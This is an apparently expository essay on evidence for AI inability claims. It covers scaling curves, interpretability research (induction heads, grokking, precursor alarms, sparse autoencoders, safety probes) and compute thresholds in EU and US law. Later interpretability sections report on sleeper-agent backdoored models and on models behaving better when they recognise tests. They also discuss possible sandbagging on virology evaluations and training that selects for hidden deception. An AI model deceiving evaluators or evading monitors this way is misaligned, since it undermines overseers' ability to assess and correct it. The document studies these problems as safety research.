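Suppose a developer's curve predicts that its next model will be unable to help a novice make a pathogen, but there is a 5% chance that the prediction is wrong. If it is wrong, releasing the model without special safeguards would do $1 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $50 million. An examination would cost $1 million and prevent the harm. An official deciding whether to examine the model should therefore do so, since even a 0.1% chance of danger would justify the cost. Releasing the model without safeguards would save $10 million, which would justify only a chance of danger below 1%, so a board should not do it based on the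 curve alone. The figures are invented, and money is a crude measure of deaths, but a reason to suspect danger is enough to justify an examination, and releasing the model without safeguards requires a reason to dismiss that danger.

A screening claim therefore doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism. An official can check the compute threshold against existing models and lower it if dangerous models start to appear below it. The main risk is that nobody checks, because better training methods gradually make even a well-chosen threshold obsolete.

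A forecast made without knowing the mechanism should reflect that uncertainty in its margin of error. A forecaster who has predicted similar abilities over similar distances can base the margin on the errors of those predictions. One who is extrapolating much further, or to a new recipe, has no such record and should state a much wider margin. If the margin is so wide that no plausible result would fall outside it, the forecast has the same defect as the strong scaling hypothesis, which is that no plausible result would count against it. A planner can still prepare for several possible dates and revise the plan when the next model comes out.

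Developers have fewer chances to correct a mistaken inability claim. Howick and colleagues suggest introducing an uncertain treatment slowly and adjusting it based on the results. A developer can do this with a model on its own servers by starting with a few customers and withdrawing access if those customers find something dangerous. But it can't recall published weights, and one successful attack may do irreversible harm.

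A scaling curve also comes from tests under only a few of the conditions that an inability claim has to cover. This doesn't matter when the model is very weak. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, struggled to stay coherent for more than a page or so, and people could conclude without knowing its mechanisms that it couldn't guide a novice through months of laboratory work. It fell so far short that no plausible improvement from prompting or tools would have changed that conclusion. Frontier models no longer fall that far short in biology, where they already outperform experts on written tests.

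Near the margin, a developer needs reason to think the model's failures would survive a determined effort to fix them. Extensive fine-tuning and skilled red-teaming can provide part of that reason by testing the changes an attacker would try. Knowing the mechanism might provide more, but only if that knowledge is complete enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that researchers who identify one internal computation often can't tell whether others contribute to the same behaviour. Even if the pathogen developer showed that its model lacks one route to the right answer, the model might have another, just as the heart drugs had an effect that the doctors' theory didn't include.

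## What interpretability can add

The pathogen developer's scaling curve can't show why its model fails a virology question. Mechanistic interpretability might, because researchers study what the internal parts of a trained network compute. To support a safety claim, a causal account of an ability would have to do three things.

1. Name the components that the ability needs.
2. Show by intervention that they matter. If researchers switch these components off, the ability should disappear, and if they switch off everything else, it should survive.
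3. Let researchers tell, in another model or earlier in the same training run, whether the components are present, absent or still forming.

A claim that a model cannot do something also requires evidence that no other components could do the same job. Researchers have come closest to providing all the required evidence for very simple abilities in small models.

### Induction heads

A transformer processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers, called activations, and components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head calculates a second list of numbers, called a key, for each earlier token, and compares the current token with that key to determine how much information to copy.

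*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a story mentions "the Dursleys", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and later reaches "the Durs", these heads continue the pattern with "leys".

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each token's activations a record of the token before it. The activations for "leys" now include the information that "urs" came just before.
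2. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token, "urs", with these records. It finds the match at "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences that the model has never seen. It may also be the basis of in-context learning, the more general tendency of models to get better at predicting a text as they process more of it. In-context learning lets a user teach a model a task with a few examples in the prompt.

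Olsson's team measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference stayed below 0.15 nats for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4 nats, which makes the correct token roughly 1.5 times as probable, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during that rise. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the training loss, whereas most abilities arrive without visibly changing the average loss, as in the quantization model.

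Two things that happen together may have a common cause. Perhaps the models learned at that point how to combine layers in general, and induction heads were only one of the results. Olsson and colleagues therefore intervened. They switched off individual attention heads in small models, and found that almost all the in-context learning in models built only from attention layers depended on induction heads. They also altered the architecture so that the key for token j became

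s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. Each key can now carry information about the preceding token, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally never acquire much in-context learning, acquired it with this change, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the second experiment gives better evidence that the mechanism produces the ability, because altering the architecture changed whether and when the ability formed. Switching off a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs that head at that point.

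The account also fits a new kind of mistake. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Potter" does. The models got worse at predicting "Potter" there when induction heads formed, as expected of a mechanism that repeats earlier text. An average loss curve does not indicate that some predictions will get worse.

The evidence is weaker for large models. The team had no results from switching off heads in its full-scale models and only about 15 training snapshots of each. It says the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models is mainly correlational.

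### Hidden progress before sudden generalisation

Some small networks memorise their training examples early, fail on new ones for a long time, and then quite abruptly get those right too. Researchers call this grokking. Anyone who watched only the test score would see the ability appear without warning.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They had trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, about 3,800 sums, and tested it on the rest. The network had arrived at a method that nobody programmed:

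1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number. The angle is like the position of a clock hand.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles by standard identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result is the position of the hand for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it turns the hand back by c and takes the cosine, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 only when c is the right answer.
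4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

One value of k would not be enough, because the closest wrong answer would have a cosine of 0.998. But different wrong answers come close for different values of k, so the right answer stands out in the sum.

The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. When they removed the components for the five values of k, called the key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other components slightly improved its performance.

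They then turned these two tests into progress measures, which track a mechanism while it forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with the key frequencies removed, and it rises as the network starts to depend on them. Restricted loss is the loss with only the key frequencies kept, and it falls as the mechanism begins to work by itself. They applied both measures to copies of the network saved during training and found that training had three phases.

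| Phase | Passes through the training data | Score on new sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Poor | The key frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still poor | The mechanism grows steadily |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Rises to nearly 100% | The memorised answers fade |

The mechanism therefore grew for some 8,000 passes while the test score stayed flat. The score jumped only after weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, had removed the memorised answers that were interfering with the mechanism.

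A safety team would like to have this kind of warning but couldn't have used it in advance, because Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network to find which frequencies it used before they could define the measures. They also say they have no way to predict when the jump will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede new abilities is retrospective in this way.

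The pattern appears in language models as well as in clock arithmetic. The same review describes models whose circuits for recalling facts formed while their factual knowledge had stopped improving, just before it improved rapidly. In another experiment, attention heads that follow grammatical relations formed before the model did well on a grammar test, and suppressing these heads delayed the improvement.

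### Forecasting an ability from its precursor

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to make such predictions before the event. This single-author preprint uses small models, but its tests are stricter than usual. An induction head in an ordinary transformer needs records from a previous-token head, so Howe used the previous-token head as a precursor.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. The models learned to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. An alarm set to go off when the previous-token attention head reached a fixed strength did so a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training run.

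For comparison, Howe set a second alarm on the training loss and chose its threshold with hindsight to make it as good as possible. Both alarms predicted which runs would acquire the ability first with a rank correlation of 0.977, so correlation alone would have made them look equally useful. But the loss alarm detected the change as it was happening, with a median warning of only 50 steps and, at worst, an alarm that came 25 steps too late.

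An alarm is also useless if it goes off whether or not the ability is coming. To count false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models that could not acquire the ability. Ten were trained on text without any repetition, so copying did not help them, and five had only one layer. The precursor alarm did not go off for any of the 15.

Howe then designed a language to make the alarm fail. In the first language, a previous-token head was useful only if the text repeated itself. In the new one, the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so the head was useful even without repetition. The head formed in all ten models that Howe had blocked from copying, so the alarm was wrong each time.

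A combined rule did much better. It required a previous-token head and early signs of copying in the model's predictions, both at the same check. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked models. In ten models that did acquire the ability, it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps and exactly predicted the order in which they acquired it. Ten cases without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Counting all 33 blocked models in the project lowers that limit to about 9%, if future cases resemble these.

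In the first language, the precursor and the ability occurred together because of the training text, and they no longer did when the text changed. Induction in these models still depends on a previous-token head, but such a head can form for other reasons, so its presence is poor evidence that the ability is coming. Its absence is better evidence that the model lacks the ability, which is what an inability claim requires. This holds only for a given architecture. The altered one-layer models in the 2022 study learned from context without a previous-token head because their architecture performed the same function.

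Knowing the mechanism helped Howe design the trap, but some of Howe's predictions were still wrong. Howe had expected false alarms in the first language too, and there were none. The 975-step gap also depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the time the ability took to arrive, so multiplying the alarm time by 1.19 gives a better forecast than adding a fixed number of steps. This rule passed a test on five new runs, but nobody knows why the fraction is so stable.

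Howe registered the predictions in a public repository, not with an independent body, and tested only one ability. A frontier developer would also lack most of what made the forecast possible, because it trains one very large model instead of 30 and has no blocked versions for comparison. The pathogen developer could make small blocked models by filtering virology out of their training text. But it would first have to know which internal structure to watch, and nobody has identified a precursor for most of the abilities that worry safety teams.

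### How much of a large model researchers can explain

The mechanisms that researchers have traced in most detail perform simple tasks. Besides induction and clock arithmetic, these tasks include ordinary addition in toy models and, in a small version of GPT-2, identifying who receives something in a sentence. For example, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

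Even these accounts have gaps. In the clock-arithmetic network, a single key frequency accounted for most of the activity of each of 433 neurons out of 512, and the researchers' formula described the other 79 less well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a more cautionary case, in which three teams carefully studied tiny networks trained on a related family of mathematical problems called group operations. The first team published an explanation in 2023, the second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and the third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

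An explanation can also go out of date. The components that carry out an algorithm may change during training while the algorithm stays the same, and some induction heads later take on a different role. The pathogen developer would have to recheck its explanation after every round of post-training.

For larger models, researchers rely mostly on simplified substitutes. Because of superposition, a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers look at the text that activates each entry, or feature, and give it a label such as "toxins". By mid-2024 they could do this for models with billions of parameters. Later methods connect the features into diagrams of how a model reaches an answer, but building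 the substitute for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied such a method to one of Anthropic's models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. One method, PISCES, uses them to find and edit the parameters associated with a concept. It reduced models' accuracy on the chosen concepts to nearly the level of guessing and left their general abilities mostly intact. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simple classifiers did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Critics also point out that an autoencoder may reproduce a model's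 activations without performing the same computation, and that a feature with a convincing label may have no effect on the model's answers. Two autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds may also produce different features.

The favourable and unfavourable results don't conflict, because they concern different uses of autoencoders. An autoencoder is good enough for removing a model's knowledge of toxins if its dictionary contains the most important features. Researchers could show that a model has no such knowledge only if the dictionary contained every relevant feature and they had labelled each one correctly.

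### Probes

A safety team that only wants to know whether a model is handling a harmful request can use a much simpler tool called a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The most basic kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers label examples as harmful or harmless and adjust the weights until the scores separate the two groups. The probe can then check new requests with almost no extra computation.

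Wu and Wei (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that probes follow their own scaling laws. They built six datasets of up to a million examples each, arranged in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, a user asks which printer makes convincing banknotes in the harmful example and convincing stage money in the harmless one. They trained probes on 20 models from five families. They measured error as the chance that a probe scores a random harmless example higher than a random harmful one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

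With plenty of labelled examples, the error followed a power law:

E = A / N^α

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. For the Qwen2.5 family and a test of telling true statements from false ones, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. The error fell from 0.18 for the model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for the one with 72 billion, or by about 14% with each doubling of size. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labelled examples. To get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, the probe needed about 8,200 examples on the smallest model and 240 on the largest.

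Wu and Wei fitted the law to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error for the next one up. Their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the last two models. That margin is fairly loose, since 0.02 is more than a third of the error on the largest Qwen2.5 model. The constants also have to be fitted again for each family, because doubling the model size cut the error by 24% in one family and by 7% in another.

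This is fairly good news for a team that monitors models, because harmful requests become easier to detect as models grow. But a probe shows only that a model's activations contain certain information, not that the model uses it. If a probe predicts which virology questions a model will answer correctly, it may be detecting the model's knowledge of viruses, or it may just as well be detecting the rare words that hard questions contain. In the second case, erasing what the probe detects would leave the model's answers unchanged.

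To find out which, researchers have to remove or strengthen the pattern that the probe detects and check whether the model's answers change. Wu and Wei measured detection and did not set out to explain the models' behaviour. Even a successful intervention has limits as an explanation, because changing one pattern may disturb others or produce the expected behaviour by an unintended route.

A probe that relies on correlation may stop working when training changes, much like the precursor alarm in the trap language. In Howe's grokking experiments, one probe seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed a confirmation test, because it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's changes to the training rather than the approach of the ability.

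### Finding a danger and ruling one out

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains formally why it's harder to rule out a danger than to find one. If φ(s) is a model's internal representation of a situation s, a probe's reading is p(φ(s)). When the readings for two situations differ, the model must represent them differently, because the same representation would give the same reading, but equal readings don't show that the representations are the same. For example, a probe that reads only the first of two numbers can't tell (1, 0) from (1, 1), although the model may treat them quite differently. A probe can therefore establish that a distinction is absent only if its reading preserves all the information in the representation. Practical probes reduce thousands of numbers to one, so they lose nearly all of that information.

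Searching for circuits runs into the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of researchers who examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception. If they had initially thought there was a 10% chance that such a circuit existed, and that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, finding nothing would reduce the chance only to 7.2%. Searching 90% would reduce it to 1.1%, which is still too high for a catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how to measure what share of a model's computation an analysis has covered.

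These limits are central to a dispute about what interpretability can assure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the hopeful case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive, and he said Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The best reason to want this is that a model might behave well in tests only because it is being tested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts the principle that honest and deceptive behaviour may look the same from outside but should come from different internal algorithms.

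Neel Nanda, who led the study of clock arithmetic and is a co-author of that paper, is much more doubtful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that neither interpretability nor any other current approach is likely to give high confidence that a very capable model is safe, and that developers should treat interpretability as one layer of defence among several. The Google DeepMind paper likewise says that interpretability seems very far from providing the confidence needed for a safety case based on understanding the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also says that interpretability may detect deception but does not certify its absence.

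Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. A scan that detected most problems would meet Amodei's target, but Nanda's objection would still hold because the scan would miss some. It would be very valuable to an official deciding which models to examine. A board that has to accept or reject an inability claim needs to know about the problems the scan misses, and on that question Nanda's argument is stronger. Amodei's target year is also close, and current methods still explain only a fraction of what models do.

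Interpretability has succeeded in detecting hidden behaviour in models. Researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Ordinary behavioural tests missed this, but other researchers could detect it from the models' activations. They already knew the behaviour was there, which made it easier to find than an unknown one.

Interpretability has also begun to appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. For the card on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic's researchers found internal representations linked to recognising that a situation was a test. When they suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Its good results had depended partly on recognising the tests, which the researchers could not have learned from the scores alone. The same approach might show that a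 model is deliberately failing a virology test, which would refute a false claim of inability, but it is much less able to confirm a true one.

Better detection can make the problem worse if developers use it carelessly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that if developers remove the deception they can detect but not its causes, they may end up selecting models that are good at hiding it.

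### Whether dangerous abilities have mechanisms of their own

Helping a novice make a pathogen takes several skills, unlike induction or clock arithmetic, which are single, well-defined computations. The model has to recall facts about viruses, understand what the novice is asking, keep track of a long procedure and work out from a vague description what has gone wrong. It needs all of these skills except the first to help someone brew beer. Similarly, a model that attacks a network has to read code, find mistakes and write programs, as any programming assistant does. Researchers are therefore unlikely to find a separate circuit for cyberattacks.

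Specialised knowledge is the main exception. The filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance* showed that hazardous biological knowledge is at least partly separable from other abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later study that filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Token filtering did less damage to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep, and it worked better as models grew over a hundredfold range of scale. Results from PISCES also suggest that knowledge of some topics is separable enough to edit.

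Developers may be able to increase the separation between the parts of a network that handle different tasks. Gradient routing lets only a chosen part of the network learn from selected data, so the developer can later switch that part off. In another experiment, a model trained on its tasks one after another learned them in more separate circuits. Neither result shows that a developer could isolate a broad skill such as planning in a frontier model, where many tasks depend on it.

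Shared skills create the same problem as the trap language. There, the previous-token head formed because it was useful for something else, and it set off the alarm every time. Components for reading, planning and troubleshooting will form in every capable model because ordinary customers need them, so an alarm based on them would go off for every frontier model, including the harmless ones.

An inability claim doesn't strictly require a dedicated mechanism. As in comparative process tracing, researchers could look for a bottleneck, here a necessary component that the model lacks and that users can't supply themselves. That rules out most facts. The ability to stay on track through a long procedure is harder for users to supply, but developers train their models to do this. The most promising bottleneck is practical knowledge that the developer has kept out of the training data and that users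 can't easily find elsewhere. Virology may involve enough of this knowledge to support a claim about pathogens, but it's hard to think of an equivalent for cyberattacks.

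## Compute thresholds in law

The pathogen developer can't yet show regulators why its model fails, and before training it has no model to examine. But it does know how much compute it plans to use, and several governments impose duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold, measured in FLOP. A training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be five times the European Union's threshold but only half of California's.

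### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. It therefore treats compute only as evidence of capability, and a developer can argue that its model lacks these capabilities despite exceeding the threshold.

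Article 52 sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply it.

1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates the total compute it will use. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, although the model doesn't exist yet.
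2. The developer may argue in its notification that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It bears the burden of proof, and should include benchmark results, either measured or forecast. The guidelines mention scaling analyses as a basis for such forecasts.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument, and the developer's duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts it, the developer must notify again when the facts change substantially.

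A downstream scaling law can therefore serve as legal evidence. The developer only needs it to support a fairly modest claim, that its model will be less capable overall than the leading models. The developer does not have to show that the model can't help with a pathogen. Promised safeguards don't count, because the Commission treats them as ways of reducing a risk that is still present.

A developer in this category must evaluate its model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The Act doesn't treat models below 10^25 FLOP as safe, since the Commission can also place them in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include compute, the number of parameters, the training data and the types of input and output.

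These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Arab48 (2026) reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* that in October the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies to questions about their safety and security measures. Such questions do not imply that a company has broken the law.

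### Counting the operations

The Commission lets developers estimate compute from the model's design, using the 6ND formula where it fits, or from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the fraction of that speed achieved. A developer with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days, using the guidelines' figures of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip's peak speed and 50% for utilisation.

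The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may be just over the 10^25 threshold. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. The choice of what to count can change the total by much more than 30%.

| Developers must count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training of the model | Experiments that only teach the staff something |
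| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights built into the model | Training a larger model from which this one is distilled |
| | Training separate reward models, and safety testing |

Suppose a developer uses a model with 500 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of private text. At 2N operations per token, this takes 10^25 FLOP. The developer then trains a new model of the same size on the best trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The legal total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the 6ND figure. The scaling laws in earlier sections use the smaller figure, so they can't be applied directly to the legal total.

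Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pre-training for this reason. They also argue that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. This second argument is weaker now, because counting only pre-training would miss about half of Grok 4's compute if the reports about its reinforcement learning are right. The Commission's total is harder to relate to a scaling law but less likely to become obsolete.

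The exemption for distillation is a more serious weakness. A developer could train a very large model but release only a small model trained to imitate it. The compute used to generate private text for the small model counts toward the threshold, but the compute used to train the large model doesn't. The small model could then have much of the large one's ability and still be below the threshold.

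The rule for people who modify someone else's model is also a poor way to identify dangerous modifications. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, modifiers normally take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning a model with 200 billion parameters on 300 million tokens, the amount used to attack the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, takes about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly nine thousand times less than the threshold. The rule determines who is legally responsible for a model, and almost nobody who fine-tunes one for a harmful purpose would trigger it.

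### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Developers planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share red-teaming results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

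In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold but adds a revenue test for the heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Other criteria | Main duties | Status |
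|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Capability is the underlying test; the Commission can designate models below the line | Notify, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
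| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence models | None | Notify the government, report security measures and share test results | Revoked in January 2025 |

The two state laws are mainly about disclosure. They rest on the claim that the public should know how large companies training at this scale handle catastrophic risks, which could be true even if most of their models are harmless. The European presumption rests on the factual claim that models above 10^25 FLOP are among the most capable in the world, which becomes less true as more ordinary models exceed that threshold.

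### What a filter can miss

The screening claim behind a compute threshold can stay true while the threshold misses more and more dangerous models. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that developers release 1,000 models in a year, 30 of them above the threshold. Five of those 30 are dangerous, as is one of the 970 below it. A regulator that examines only the 30 finds five of the six dangerous models and avoids 970 examinations.

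Two years later, 60 of 1,000 models are above the line, and ten of those are dangerous. Better training methods have also produced ten dangerous models below it. A model above the line is still about 16 times as likely to be dangerous as one below it (17% compared with 1.1%), so compute still predicts danger fairly well, but the regulator now misses half of the dangerous models. To find this out, it would have to examine some models below the line, such as a random sample, and none of the four rules requires that.

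### The dispute between Heim and Hooker

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter. A developer can estimate it cheaply before training, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without learning trade secrets. A developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold will usually get a weaker model. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use thresholds to get information and to make developers investigate the risks, but not to determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. If regulators require precautions on the basis of compute alone, developers should be able to drop them once tests show the precautions are unnecessary.

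*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al.) reaches much the same conclusion and calls for a way to update the threshold. It also suggests that courts could treat high training compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm. That use needs care, because a defendant could argue that low compute made the harm unforeseeable, and a threshold used as a filter does not support that inference.

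*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the compute thresholds governments have set are shortsighted and likely to fail. Nobody has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Better data, further training and longer reasoning improve small models without adding much to their training compute. Once FLOP becomes a legal target, developers have a reason to exploit any vagueness in how to count it.

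Some of Hooker's evidence concerns model size instead of compute. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Another of her examples is stronger evidence about compute. Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B outperformed it with about 15 trillion tokens and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much compute.

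Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. They have a point, since neither the executive order nor the AI Act bans a model because of its compute. But a threshold used as a filter still has to catch enough of the dangerous models, and Hooker's evidence about small models bears directly on whether it does. Heim and Koessler also concede that the risk at any given level of compute is very uncertain.

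Events since 2024 have helped both sides. The Commission's guidelines answered much of Hooker's complaint about vague counting, at least in Europe. But longer reasoning has become a standard way to improve models, and Ord warns that this may make thresholds less useful for triggering scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after OpenAI announced o1, suggests that laws could count reinforcement learning or even inference compute. The EU already counts reinforcement learning, which is easy to include. Inference is harder to count because users decide how much of it to buy after the developer has filed its estimate.

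### Real models on the wrong side

DeepSeek's R1 is probably the clearest example of a capable model below the European threshold. DeepSeek built it on its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The legal count would also include the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data, but these are unlikely to have tripled the total. When R1 came out in January 2025, it performed about as well on hard mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available.

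The EU's duties didn't apply yet, but the presumption wouldn't have covered R1 even though its capabilities arguably met the Act's definition. The Commission could have designated R1 after seeing its results, but by then anyone could have downloaded the weights. Even if R1 met the definition, its strong results in mathematics don't show that it was dangerous.

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP may have a similar problem. Reports about Grok 4's reinforcement learning suggest that its training took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If so, GPT-5 took about a fifth of that, or 4 × 10^25. These are rough outside estimates, but they would place one of the most capable models of 2025 below the threshold. California requires developers to publish a report only for new models above the threshold, so a future model like GPT-5 might be exempt even if its developer had already trained a larger one.

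The opposite error is to include a model that doesn't need the scrutiny. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies. Because the model came out in 2024, Meta has until August 2027 to comply, when the model will be three years old and far behind the most advanced ones. Meta could contest the classification, but it would have to prepare an argument and the Commission would have to read it.

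The guidelines give clearer examples for a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech would meet this threshold, but the Commission would exclude it because it can't do a wide range of tasks. False positives like this are easy to correct when officials can examine what a model does.

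### Raising or lowering the line

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP has grown quickly. Hooker expected the AI Act to affect only a handful of models when it took effect. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, assumed that the duties it covers would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

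Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio have also supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, and the amended Act of July 2026 keeps it at 10^25. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission, propose regular reviews.

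Hooker proposes instead a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models. This would keep the number of examinations manageable and follow the frontier, where new abilities are most likely to appear. For a known danger, though, the threshold moves in the wrong direction. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears at 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold starts there and rises fivefold a year with the largest training runs. If the compute required for the ability falls threefold a year, then after two years the threshold is at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and the ability requires only 1.1 × 10^25. A model trained with 225 times less compute than the threshold could then have the ability.

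Heim and Koessler write that regulators should lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, but might raise it if models at a given scale prove harmless or society learns to defend itself. Pistillo and colleagues add that scrutinising frontier models can allow time to prepare defences before an ability spreads to cheaper models. That is a good argument for a rising threshold only if somebody uses the time. A regulator worried about both new and familiar dangers probably needs two triggers: a compute threshold that rises with the frontier, and a test for known dangerous abilities that also covers smaller models.

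### Other triggers

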